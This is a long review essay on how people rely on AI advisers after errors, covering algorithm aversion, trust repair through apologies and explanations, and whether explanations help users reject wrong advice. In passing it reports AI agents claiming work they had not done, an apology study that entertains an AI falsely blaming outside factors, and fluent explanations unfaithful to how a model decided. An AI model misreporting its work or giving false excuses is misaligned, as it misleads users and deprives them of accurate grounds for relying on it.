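The size of an algorithm's error, at least relative to a human's, affects whether people drop it. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, experimenters told participants about the previous error of an AI or a human forecaster. Aversion to the AI disappeared as its reported error shrank or the human's grew. Participants did not abandon the AI when they learned that both had made the same error. This conflicts with Dietvorst and colleagues' conclusion that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after the same mistake. The results may differ because reading an error figure affects people less than watching forecasts miss, but neither set of experiments tests that.

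The harm an error could do also matters. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people take the role of either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media, and watch an AI system classify 14 images. For most participants, the system made one mistake, a false alarm that was either severe or mild and came first, last or somewhere in between.

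Trust was lowest when a severe mistake came last, at 2.72 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.35 after a mild mistake in the same position. Both groups had seen 13 right answers and one wrong one, so people who only counted errors would have given the same ratings. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The pairwise differences were significant only in the military setting. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no mistake, the combined effect of severity and timing was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

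The severity effect may mean that people felt the error as a loss, but they may also have taken a severe mistake as stronger evidence that the system is bad at interpreting images, and as a sign that its next mistake could be serious. Participants had no money at stake, and they rated their trust without having to rely on the system afterwards.

Evidence on how the timing of an error affects trust is inconsistent. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* describes research by Antino Kim in which early errors reduced trust more than late ones, the opposite of what Freel and colleagues found. A small student experiment described by the Berlin University Alliance measured reliance as well as trust. Participants rated the system as more trustworthy when its error came early, but the weight they gave to its advice did not differ significantly. After a late error, people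 rate the system before they can see it perform well again, so low ratings do not necessarily predict what they will do next.

People can also stop using an AI system on one task because of its errors on another. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 611 people to predict how much water two fictional crops needed. Participants got a tip about which weather reading to watch for the easy crop, but had to work out the rule themselves for the hard one. They saw 20 past predictions by an AI system for each crop, made ten practice predictions with feedback, and then decided in each round, separately for each crop, whether to hand the prediction to the AI.

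Participants whose AI made the best possible predictions for both crops delegated the easy crop to it 46% of the time in one version of the experiment and 52% in another. The rates were only 35% and 41% among participants whose AI was equally good on the easy crop but made systematic errors on the hard one. These participants had already seen 30 of the AI's predictions for the easy crop, so its errors on the hard one should have barely changed their view of how well it predicted the easy one.

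In the reverse arrangement, when the AI made constant, moderate errors on the easy crop, people delegated the hard crop more often (82% of the time, against 71% with an AI that was good at both). When the AI instead made large errors on the easy crop half the time, delegation of the hard crop did not change significantly. A general dislike of systems that err can't explain the increase. Participants reported less trust in the AI overall but more confidence in its predictions for the hard crop, perhaps because these looked better next to its poor predictions for the easy one.

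Erlei and colleagues also varied the random noise in the crops' water needs, which causes errors that no forecaster can avoid. In one case the noise was small but present in every round, and in the other it was zero in 80% of rounds and large in the rest. When the analysis accounted for people's attitudes to risk and comfort with numbers, they tended to use the AI less for the hard crop in the second case, even though it was often perfect there. The preference for exact forecasts described in the previous section suggests the opposite. Rounds without noise seem to have made people more confident in themselves, even though their own predictions were slightly worse.

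### Which explanation fits?

Belief updating explains much of this. It predicts that people will respond to how the AI's error compares with a human's, as they did in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, and that reliance will recover as good advice accumulates, as it did in the flood experiment. On Erlei and colleagues' easy crop, people who outperformed a faulty AI used it 10% to 20% of the time, while those who did worse than it still used it about 55% of the time. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* likewise modelled participants' choices in a deepfake-spotting experiment, and found that their willingness to agree with the AI depended on a changing level of trust, based on how able they expected it to be.

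But evidence does not always make people's estimates more accurate. In the largest of the 2015 experiments, the model beat participants by about 4 ranks. The control group, which had seen no forecasts, expected a gap of 3.0 ranks on average, while people who had seen ten rounds from both forecasters expected only 1.75.

These participants still thought, on average, that the model was better, yet 58% of them chose their own judgment over the model's. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. People seem to want the algorithm to have a clear advantage before they hand over a decision, which fits Dietvorst's idea that their own method is the default. On this view, seeing the algorithm err matters because it makes that advantage look smaller, even if some of it remains.

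There is less support for the idea that people drop algorithms because they expect machines to be perfect. In the smaller airline experiment, people who had watched the model rated its performance against their expectations at 2.99 or 3.11 on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), so on average it did about as well as they had expected. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* found that people turned away from an AI because its error was larger than the one they expected from a human, not because it performed worse than they had expected of an AI. Participants in the flood experiment expected no more of the algorithm than of the expert.

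Dietvorst and colleagues also tested Einhorn's idea that a human forecast at least might be perfect. In the largest experiment, every group thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Even among participants who believed this, seeing the model perform reduced the share who chose it from 63% to 55%. Dietvorst and Bharti's later work on uncertain tasks found that people held the opposite belief, so the hope of a perfect human forecast may matter only where the outcome is very hard to predict.

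People may also hold errors against algorithms because they believe algorithms cannot learn. Participants in the 2015 experiments rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and the model as better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), suggests that if people see an algorithm as a fixed rule, they take an error as a sign that the rule is bad, whereas a person who errs might do better next time. She also points out that people can prefer a human without being averse to algorithms, since aversion implies some emotion.

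Lombrozo's account is plausible, but it also implies that a run of good advice should restore reliance quickly, which its supporters might not expect. If an algorithm's accuracy never changes, its successes are as informative about the future as its errors. The rapid recovery in the flood experiment fits this prediction. The ratings are weaker evidence because the researchers collected them for exploratory purposes, after participants had made their choice.

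A wish for control may also reduce reliance on algorithms, but it exists before any error, so it doesn't explain why seeing the model perform changed people's choices. Erlei and colleagues cite several experiments in which people used an algorithm more when they could influence its output, and Indiana University reports that people were more willing to rely on AI when they could adjust how much they depended on it. Even a small amount of control seems to help. In the last of the 2015 experiments, participants chose between the model and a stranger, with no control over either, and seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it. More of them chose the model than in the first experiment, where the alternative was their own forecasts, so control or pride may lower reliance in general without making people more sensitive to errors.

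Betrayal aversion, a strong dislike of having one's trust violated, doesn't explain well why people drop an algorithm after seeing it err. *Till Tech Do Us Part* reports an experimental financial market in which a human and an algorithmic adviser posed an identical risk of betrayal. Betrayal aversion made people less willing to delegate to the human, which reduced their later earnings by 20%, but the researchers found no betrayal aversion towards the algorithm. If people experienced bad advice as a betrayal, they should abandon human advisers sooner than algorithms. People still penalise human advisers for bad advice. In *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), which studied a human expert working with an AI assistant, poor advice damaged both trust and the expert's perceived expertise.

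*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) discusses loss aversion as a mechanism separate from control and from people's reactions to algorithmic failure. The experiments here give some reason for that separation, because belief updating explains why reliance falls and recovers but not why people want such a large advantage before they use the algorithm. Loss aversion could help set that threshold, as could pride or habit, but none of these experiments measured loss aversion (λ).

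### Why people may not come back

Participants in the flood experiment saw the adviser's forecast and the true river level in every round, whether or not they used the advice. Outside the laboratory, people who stop consulting an adviser also stop seeing when it is right, so their low opinion of it has no chance to improve.

The user from the previous section is right 70% of the time and starts with an estimate of 8/10 for an adviser that is right 80% of the time. Suppose that such users stop looking at the adviser for good if their estimate ever drops below 70%. About one in four will eventually see a bad enough run of advice to leave, even though the adviser is better than they are. All those who left would eventually return if they kept watching. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because a user who thinks too highly of a poor adviser keeps using it and seeing it fail.

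Even people who read the advice may not learn whether it was right. For example, a car buyer who sees that the adviser rated a price as reasonable, but passes on the car, never takes it to a mechanic and so never learns that the rating was correct.

People who keep using a system despite its failures seem to take those failures more calmly. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of just recommending what to do. Participants read about five kinds of failure, such as an agent reporting work it had not done, and said whether they had experienced each kind and how likely they would be to delegate to an agent again. On a five-point scale, willingness to delegate was 0.87 points lower for failures people considered plausible but had not experienced than for failures they had experienced.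 They also rated the failures they had only imagined as more serious and harder to notice.

These users may have learned from experience that they could catch and repair the failures. One of them had thrown away an agent's changes and redone the work by hand, but was still somewhat likely to delegate again. But Mittal and colleagues recruited people who used agents often. Anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure was unlikely to be in the sample, so the survey can't show that failures rarely drive people away. The ratings also measure only what people said they would do, which may differ from what they did.

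Losing feedback makes it harder to tell whether loss aversion affects recovery. Of the two car buyers in the previous section who could pass on a car, the one with a λ of 1 kept following the adviser after its first error, and the one with a λ of 2.25 stopped. With the same stakes, the second buyer would follow it again once their estimate of its accuracy reached 76%, which would take only two correct verdicts. The first buyer sees those verdicts confirmed because they keep buying cars, but the second buyer doesn't see them confirmed and so doesn't return to the adviser.

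A researcher comparing the two buyers a year later would find that the more loss-averse one had not gone back to the algorithm, even if both would learn equally well from the same evidence. An explanation might bring that buyer back just by persuading them to have the next two cars checked.

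## Does explaining a failure restore reliance?

People often trust an AI adviser more after it has explained a mistake. But trust also returns when the adviser starts being right again, and in one study of financial advice it recovered almost as much without an explanation as with one. Most experiments measured only what people said about the adviser. The few that also measured behaviour suggest that a message after an error can change what people do without changing how much they say they trust the system. Hardly any experiments checked whether people went back to following good advice in particular, though explanations can probably help most with that.

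### Four things a message can do

Suppose the used-car adviser judges prices partly from photographs. It has just marked an overpriced car as reasonable because the photograph was too blurred to show a dented door. The company could respond in several ways:

- identify the cause ("the system missed a dent in the door")
- mark out the cases where the error will recur ("the system is often wrong when the photograph is blurred")
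- signal a repair ("we have updated the system")
- merely reassure the buyer ("we are sorry, and we take accuracy seriously").

Knowing the cause of an error helps a buyer only if they can recognise that cause before the next decision. A buyer who hears about the missed dent still can't tell which photographs will hide another one, but one who hears that blurred photographs cause errors knows to be careful with them.

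For example, suppose the AI judges 100 cars from photographs and is right about 80 of them. It is right about only 10 of the 25 cars with blurred photographs, but 70 of the other 75. The user is right 70% of the time, whether or not the photograph is blurred.

| What the user does | Right on blurred photographs (of 25) | Right on clear photographs (of 75) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides everything alone | 17.5 | 52.5 | 70 |
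| Follows the AI everywhere | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Takes over the blurred photographs and follows the AI on the rest | 17.5 | 70 | 87.5 |

A user who stops relying on the AI after its mistake can expect to get 70 cars right. If an apology persuades them to follow it on every car, they can expect 80. If they get the explanation about the blurred photographs instead, they can expect 87.5, more than either they or the AI would get alone. But the apology raises reliance to 100% of cases and the explanation raises it only to 75%, so an experimenter who measured only how often people followed the AI would conclude that the apology worked better.

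The gain depends on the user being better than the AI at the cases they take over. If blur also reduced the user's accuracy to 40%, there would be no gain. The user also has to recognise blurred photographs, though they don't need to be very good at it. Each blurred photograph they take over adds 0.3 correct decisions on average, and each clear one they take over by mistake subtracts 0.23. Someone who took over all 25 blurred photographs would do worse than by following the AI everywhere only if they also took over at least 33 clear ones.

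If an update made the AI as accurate on blurred photographs as on clear ones, it would be right about 93 cars in 100, and the user's best strategy would then be to follow it on every photograph. If the update doesn't work but the user believes the announcement and follows the AI on every photograph, their accuracy falls from 87.5% back to 80%.

Knowing when the adviser is more likely to be wrong can also make loss aversion matter less. The buyer from earlier with a λ of 3, who could gain €700 or lose €1,000, passed on a car when the adviser was right 80% of the time. On a clear photograph, the adviser is right 93% of the time. The possible gain is worth 653 and the possible loss weighs 200, so this buyer follows the advice. On a blurred photograph, the adviser is right 40% of the time. For a buyer with a λ of 1, the gain is worth 280 and the loss weighs 600, so even that buyer would pass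 on the car. Anyone with a λ between 0.5 and 9 would make the same choices, so a designer who could give this explanation and have people believe it would hardly need to know how loss-averse those people were.

### Does trust come back anyway?

*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* reports an experiment with 294 South Korean adults who had invested in funds. They made hypothetical decisions over three rounds with advice from either an AI or a human expert. The advice was good in the first round. In the second, about two thirds of the participants learned that their chosen fund had lost money, which endangered a savings goal for medical school tuition. Half of those people then read an explanation that gave causes such as a decline in the biotech sector and the effect of global interest rates, described the system's limitations, and included advice on how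 to treat later recommendations.

Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale after every round.

| Group | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.60 | 4.88 | +0.28 |
| Error, then an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 | +0.25 |
| Error, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 | +0.18 |

The error sharply reduced trust in the second round, but by the third round average trust in every group was higher than at the start. People who had read an explanation ended up only 0.02 points above those who hadn't.

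The researchers nevertheless conclude that explanations significantly helped trust to recover, because trust changed differently across the rounds in the two groups (p < 0.001). This is hard to reconcile with the averages. The groups had almost equal trust in the first and third rounds, so most of the difference must come from the second. The researchers report that trust rose more between the second and third rounds in the group that received the explanation. If so, that group's second-round ratings must have been lower, and participants gave those ratings before they read the explanation. The larger recovery may therefore mean only that this group's trust had fallen further.

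Participants also reported whether they intended to keep using the adviser. This is closer to reliance than trust is, but no money depended on their answers. The explanation had a smaller effect on this intention than on trust, and the effect differed between human and AI advisers, so the combined result may not hold for AI alone. The ratings also cannot show whether the recovery was warranted. Participants had seen good advice in two rounds out of three, and the experiment did not test whether the explanation helped them tell good recommendations from bad ones.

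Trust changed more over the three rounds among people with higher financial literacy, and the researchers say that these people recovered more strongly after explanations. But the reported test covers everyone who saw the error, with or without an explanation, so it shows that literacy affected how trust changed, not that it altered the effect of the explanation. A claim about loss aversion would likewise require testing whether the explanation's effect varied with that trait. The study did not measure loss aversion, and the closest trait it measured, general attitude to risk, had no significant effect on how trust changed.

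*Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (Martell, Baweja and Dreslin, 2025) leaves the same question open for a different reason. In the experiment, 68 people saw a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, including a wrong answer to the third. To limit the loss of trust, the researchers showed one group confidence scores, gave another an explanation of the system's capabilities, and let a third give feedback and have some control. Trust fell immediately after the error and then rose along the same curve in all three groups, quickly at first and more slowly later.

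Every participant received one of the three aids, so the experiment can't show whether any of them helped. With about 23 people in each group, it could also have missed a moderate difference between them. Belief updating alone would produce a curve of roughly this shape. For example, a user who starts as if they had seen 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones would put the model's accuracy at 0.77 after the third question. Five more right answers would raise that to 0.83, and another five only to 0.87.

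Trust recovered far more slowly than people's ratings of how reliable the answers were, and simple counting explains this less well. Some participants expressed lasting distrust even though the model had been accurate since its early mistake. More trust was warranted, but explaining the system's capabilities restored it no more than a confidence score did. The researchers collected only ratings, so we don't know whether these participants would have rejected the model's answers.

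Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, did include a group that received no message. Half of the 300 participants judged an AI's classifications of shapes, and the other half judged its classifications of animals. Some images were easy, such as a rectangle or a horse. Others showed obscure animals like the markhor, or invented shapes with names like "pyrangle". Participants never learned the right answers, but they could see when the AI called a rectangle a circle. The AI was accurate in the first phase, inaccurate in the second and accurate again in the third. The researchers recorded whether people agreed with each classification and gave them a trust questionnaire after each phase.

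When the AI started to get images of familiar things wrong, people also relied on it less for images of unfamiliar things. That is sensible if the AI's errors on the two kinds of image are correlated. Otherwise, it is a mistake that a good failure explanation should prevent, like no longer relying on the AI for clear photographs because it got a blurred one wrong.

Before the last phase, participants saw an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, a notice that the AI's model had been updated, or no message. Trust partly recovered in the group that saw no message, as the AI became accurate again. It recovered more after a promise, more still after an apology, and most after the update notice, which raised it above its original level. Trust was lower after a denial than after no message.

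Some of this recovery was justified in every group, because the AI had improved. But its accuracy was the same whichever message people saw, so the update notice itself caused the extra trust that followed it. People who hear of a real update have reason to expect better performance, but an AI could display the same notice after a failed update, and the experiment had no group that saw the notice and then kept seeing errors. None of the four messages explained why the AI had made mistakes, so the experiment is better evidence about signals of repair and reassurance than about explanations of failure.

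A message may restore trust sooner, even if trust would eventually have returned without one. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a study of people working with a robot, trust scores recovered faster with an explanation, which was given during the failure rather than afterwards to improve the chances of recovery. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026), people built LEGO cars with guidance from a chat-based AI assistant. Trust was higher when the assistant communicated its mistakes than when it made no attempt to repair trust, and early messages tended to work better than late ones.

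How quickly reliance recovers matters more outside the laboratory than these studies can show. Participants in the financial experiment had to stay for the third round, so everyone saw the adviser do well again. A real investor might close the account after the second round. An explanation that keeps that investor for one more round may have a large effect on reliance, even though it would hardly change the final ratings in an experiment. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) lists the timing of the trust measurement as one possible reason why results in this field conflict, along with individual differences, workload and how often the system attempts a repair.

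### Should the AI take the blame?

*Apologizing artificial intelligence* (2026), as summarised in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, has the clearest measure of reliance among the studies. In its two experiments, participants estimated people's weight or attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The adviser gave several accurate estimates, made a large error, and then did nothing, apologised, or apologised and gave a cause. The researchers measured weight of advice and participants' confidence in the advice.

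When the adviser erred and apologised, weight of advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance or confidence. Apologies that gave a cause restored some reliance when people estimated weight, but not when they judged attractiveness. These apologies had no significant effect on confidence in either task, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the recovery in reliance.

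In the weight task, reliance recovered more when the apology blamed outside factors than when it blamed the AI. Messages that blamed the AI mentioned limitations such as a lack of support for specific features in the image, while those that blamed outside factors said, for example, that the information fed into the AI had not included similar images. A user could learn from either message that the AI struggles with such images, so the difference in reliance is unlikely to come from better knowledge of when the AI will fail. The researchers suggest that people think of an AI's competence as fixed, which would make a fault in the AI itself seem permanent.

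Turning this into a rule for designers would be risky, because researchers don't agree on what counts as an outside factor. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* gives the use of inaccurate data as an example of an AI taking responsibility for its own failure, while the apology study treats missing data as a reason to blame something else. A company's explanation that cites poor data could therefore fall into either category.

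Earlier work also suggests the opposite. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, 37 people rated AI agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely as more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. That sample is small, but both results may be right, because people can dislike an agent that makes excuses and still move towards its next estimate. The 162 participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) generally preferred chatbot apologies that included an explanation to rote or empathic ones, but the study did not measure whether they followed the chatbot's advice afterwards.

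According to OwnYourAI, the apology study accepts that falsely blaming outside factors might be permissible in some situations, such as keeping users calm when they depend on a navigation aid. That may be right in some emergencies, but in ordinary decision support it would remove the most useful part of an explanation. If the car adviser's designers blame a corrupted file when the system can't handle blur, the buyer has no reason to take over the blurred photographs. The false excuse may restore reliance completely, but the buyer will get 80 cars right instead of 87.5.

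### What people do after an explanation

Konopka and Wiesche compared human-like and system-like ways of recovering from an error, using customer service chatbots and other conversational agents rather than advisers that recommend a decision. In *Can “AI” Repair Trust?* (2025), they had 357 people use a chatbot in a simulated online shop. The chatbot either misunderstood the customer or failed to understand at all. It then apologised, asked a question, explained its interpretation, or offered alternatives. Every repair except the question left people with more trust than no repair did, and the human-like and system-like approaches did not differ significantly overall. Repairs the chatbot made by itself worked better than those that needed the customer's help.

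The comparison covered only trust after the conversation, so it shows that the messages helped, but not how much of the original trust would have returned without them. It also doesn't show that people used the chatbot any differently.

A later experiment with 261 participants also examined continued use. TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* reports that the two approaches again restored trust to a similar degree, but significantly more people continued to use the system after the system-like explanations. The university's example of such an explanation shows the weights of individual words, +0.78 for "jeans", +0.65 for "missing" and −0.13 for "cap", so a customer who had written about a missing cap could see what the chatbot had got wrong.

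This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can affect behaviour when trust ratings show no difference. The reason is less clear, because the system-like approach included buttons with alternative options, and people may have stayed because the buttons let them finish the task quickly rather than because they understood the error. Continued use is also not the same as appropriate reliance, since a customer may stay with a chatbot that keeps misreading their messages when calling the shop would work better.

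To judge whether reliance is deserved, researchers have to look separately at cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this than the other studies. In a simulated baggage check, 280 people supervised an AI that looked for threats in X-ray images. The AI made a series of correct decisions, then several wrong ones in a row, which were false alarms for some participants and missed threats for others. The researchers tracked how often people complied with the AI before, during and after the errors, and also asked about trust.

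The explanations in this experiment came with the AI's predictions and did not give reasons for its failures. Some participants saw a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI's prediction, and others saw similar past images. The format affected over-reliance, meaning how often people complied while the AI was wrong. How often they complied afterwards depended on whether the AI had raised false alarms or missed threats. Trust ratings depended on whether explanations appeared for every bag, only for difficult ones, or on request.

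An explanation may therefore help more during an error, when a person can still catch it, than afterwards. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't establish this or show how far compliance would have recovered without one. But a researcher who relied on the trust ratings would have focused on when the explanations appeared and might have overlooked their format, which affected whether people followed the AI when it was wrong.

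A truthful explanation may also fail to repair trust when the system did what its designers intended. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues had people follow a robot or virtual human that warned of danger on a simulated military mission. After the team ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting an error restored ratings of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while admitting a choice restored only the ability rating. Everyone received an explanation and the outcome was again measured by ratings, so the study doesn't show how much trust would have returned without an explanation or whether people would have followed the partner again.

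Errors by AI advisers can also result from choices of this kind, although users may see only the error. A designer who sets a baggage scanner to raise fewer false alarms accepts that it will miss more threats. When it misses one, the explanation "the system did not detect the object" is true but leaves out the setting. If the result from the military simulation carries over, screeners who hear the full explanation may decide that the scanner is competent but that its designers had different priorities from their own.

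## Do explanations of new advice help users know when to follow it?

An explanation of a past failure leaves the user to judge whether the same problem has returned, while reasons given with new advice address the current decision. Such reasons can help people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, but in several recent experiments they mostly made people agree with the AI adviser more often. The clearest exceptions are a logic test, where people could check the reasons against the question, and a series of experiments that gave reasons only to users with little trust.

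### What an explanation can contain

Suppose the used-car adviser marks a price as reasonable. Its designers could add an explanation in any of four common forms.

| Form | What the buyer might see | What the buyer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature highlights | A chart in which low mileage counts most towards the verdict | Compare the mileage with the service record |
| Examples | Three similar cars that sold for about the same price | Judge whether the cars really are similar |
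| Confidence score | "85% sure" | Give less weight to verdicts with low scores |
| Written reasons | A short argument about the car's age, mileage and condition | Test each statement in the argument |

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent, faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and useful if it helps people achieve their goal. Written reasons can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a language model might produce a fluent argument about mileage when the photographs determined its verdict.

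An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If the mileage really is low, that is a good reason to pay more for the car, even if the adviser's verdict didn't depend on mileage. But the buyer would learn nothing about when the adviser is likely to fail, and might wrongly conclude that the verdict is safe to follow because the mileage is correct.

### Checking the advice or being persuaded by it

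An explanation can change people's decisions by letting them check the advice or by making it more persuasive. Suppose an adviser judges 75 of 100 cars correctly, and that without explanations, users follow 70% of its correct verdicts and 60% of its wrong ones. Suppose also that a persuasive explanation wins over one in five users who would have rejected a verdict, whether the verdict is right or wrong. An explanation that users can check lets them find the right answer in one case in five, and they decide the other cases as before.

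| | Follow right advice | Reject wrong advice | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 62.5 |
| Persuasive explanation | 76% | 32% | 65 |
| Explanation that users can check | 76% | 52% | 70 |

Both explanations raise accuracy and lead users to accept more right advice, by the same amount. Only the explanation that users can check also leads them to reject more wrong advice. To do both, users have to respond to something that differs between right and wrong advice, such as a mileage that doesn't match the service record. A confidence score can also help them do both without inspecting the car, if it is lower when the adviser is wrong.

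Researchers have not always checked whether explanations affect acceptance of right and wrong advice differently. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that evaluations of explanations often use ratings of trust, confidence and understanding. According to Mishra and colleagues, a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues found that explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong advice, and later researchers developed measures that count the two separately.

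### When reasons mostly persuade

Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment shows why following right advice and overriding wrong advice should be counted separately. Half of the participants saw written reasons for the advice. They followed right advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those who saw no reasons, and their accuracy was about 3 percentage points higher. But they overrode wrong advice less often, 37.7% of the time compared with 40.0%.

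If the reasons had worked only by letting people check the advice, as in the table's last row, overriding should have risen to about 49% alongside this increase in following right advice. If they had only persuaded people, overriding should have fallen to about 34%. The actual figure is much closer to 34%, and its margin of error, roughly 32% to 44%, excludes 49%.

The reasons may still have helped participants slightly in checking the advice, because agreement rose by 4.7 points when the advice was right but only 2.3 points when it was wrong. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40), as each participant saw only four wrong verdicts.

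The reasons gave participants little to check because they drew only on photographs and technical data participants could already see. If a buyer knew a car was four years old but couldn't tell whether €9,000 was a fair price, reading that the price was fair because of the car's age would not help.

When the separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical data agreed, showing people both verdicts raised their acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but it also lowered their overriding of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. People were treating agreement as evidence that the advice was right, although the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed. When the two disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing.

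Written reasons also did not improve decisions in a field experiment on new ventures. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 early-stage innovations, producing 3,002 decisions. An earlier working paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), describes the evaluators as 72 experts and 156 community screeners. Evaluators worked without AI, with an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and written reasons. The reasons made evaluators follow the recommendation more often, but their decisions were no better than those of evaluators who saw only the recommendation. Evaluators agreed more with the AI when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the criteria.

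Accounts of this experiment differ on whether AI with written reasons was better than no AI. The 2025 conference abstract reports that people given AI recommendations, with or without written reasons, outperformed people working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. In both versions, adding reasons did not improve decisions.

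The AI's reasons had the most influence when it recommended rejecting a proposal. According to Wright, evaluators who saw these reasons rejected substantially more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that the researchers link this to negativity bias, the tendency to give negative information more weight, and to the fact that a rejection commits no resources.

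Loss aversion could produce the same pattern, because evaluators may later see a bad proposal they advanced fail, but they usually don't see what becomes of a good one they rejected. If so, more loss-averse evaluators would rely more on the AI when it recommends rejection and less when it recommends approval. Averaging reliance across both kinds of advice could hide this effect completely.

The reasons in both experiments were arguments for a conclusion, but in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) designed explanations that should have exposed the algorithm's errors. They asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from 0 to 100 after reading each CV and seeing an algorithm's rating. Three of the algorithm's ratings were accurate, and three understated the applicant's suitability by 40%. Half of the participants also saw a chart of how five features,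 such as work experience and final grade, had affected the algorithm's rating. For one underrated applicant, the chart showed that the final grade had strongly lowered the rating, although the grade on the CV was above average.

Participants found the algorithm's ratings more unexpected when they were wrong (an average of 3.36 on a five-point scale) than when they were accurate (2.74). Their own ratings also differed more from the algorithm's when it was wrong (by 26.9 points) than when it was accurate (by 14.7). The charts did not make errors seem more unexpected, and participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong ratings. They also felt that they understood the algorithm better.

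That result is less certain than the paper suggests, though it is still unlikely to be due to chance. It comes from an exploratory analysis, and the printed test statistic for the interaction (F = 7.40) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007, not below 0.001 as reported.

In the researchers' statistical model, violated expectations accounted for all of the effect of accuracy on trust. Accuracy also changed how far people moved from the algorithm's rating by 12.3 points, but violated expectations accounted for only 5.3 of those points. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the rating acted as an anchor, so people moved towards it even when it surprised them. Participants said whether the algorithm had returned the value they expected but not whether they minded, so an unexpected rating did not necessarily feel like a loss.

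### When checking is worth the effort

In a study by Cohen and colleagues, written reasons seem to have helped students both follow an AI model's right answers and correct its wrong ones. The researchers gave 80 students ten questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with the model's answers. The model was right on six of the ten. Students counted as correcting a wrong answer only if they rejected it and found the right one.

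| What students saw | Agreed with right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and reasons written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| The answer and reasons written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer and the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the AI's reasons were more accurate than the model alone, which would have scored 60%, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. Each group had only 20 students, and the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for correcting wrong advice. This is probably a copying mistake, so the strength of the evidence on correcting errors is unclear. The probabilities may have been unhelpful because the model often gave wrong answers a probability near 100%.

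The same approach didn't work for puzzles in which people had to find the missing panel in a visual pattern. In a study of 27 students, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. It stayed about the same (48.8%) when they also saw an explanation, although their confidence rose. In a separate study of 100 students, those who saw written reasons agreed with 84.2% of right answers but corrected only 16.2% of wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities agreed with 75.8% of right answers and corrected 37.5% of wrong ones, but the differences between the types of support were not statistically significant.

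An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, and the explanation is also in words, so a student can check each step against the text. In the visual puzzles, the student has to translate a sentence back into shapes and positions. This difference fits the idea that people benefit from explanations they can check, but Cohen and colleagues stress that the studies also differed in the AI models, the quality of the explanations and the spread of the probabilities.

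Users need to be able to check an explanation faster than they could make the decision themselves. Suppose a buyer needs an hour to assess a car alone and is right 70% of the time, while the adviser is right 80% of the time. The adviser's explanation gives the mileage it used, which the buyer can compare with the service record in two minutes. Suppose this check exposes half of the adviser's wrong verdicts and casts no doubt on the right ones, and the buyer then assesses the cars with exposed errors alone.

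Over 100 cars, the buyer makes 87 correct decisions and takes a little over 13 hours. Assessing every car without advice would take 100 hours and produce only 70 correct decisions. But if checking the explanation took an hour, perhaps because the buyer had to research the prices of similar cars, the total would rise to 110 hours. Few buyers would check, and the explanation would influence the others only by how convincing it sounded.

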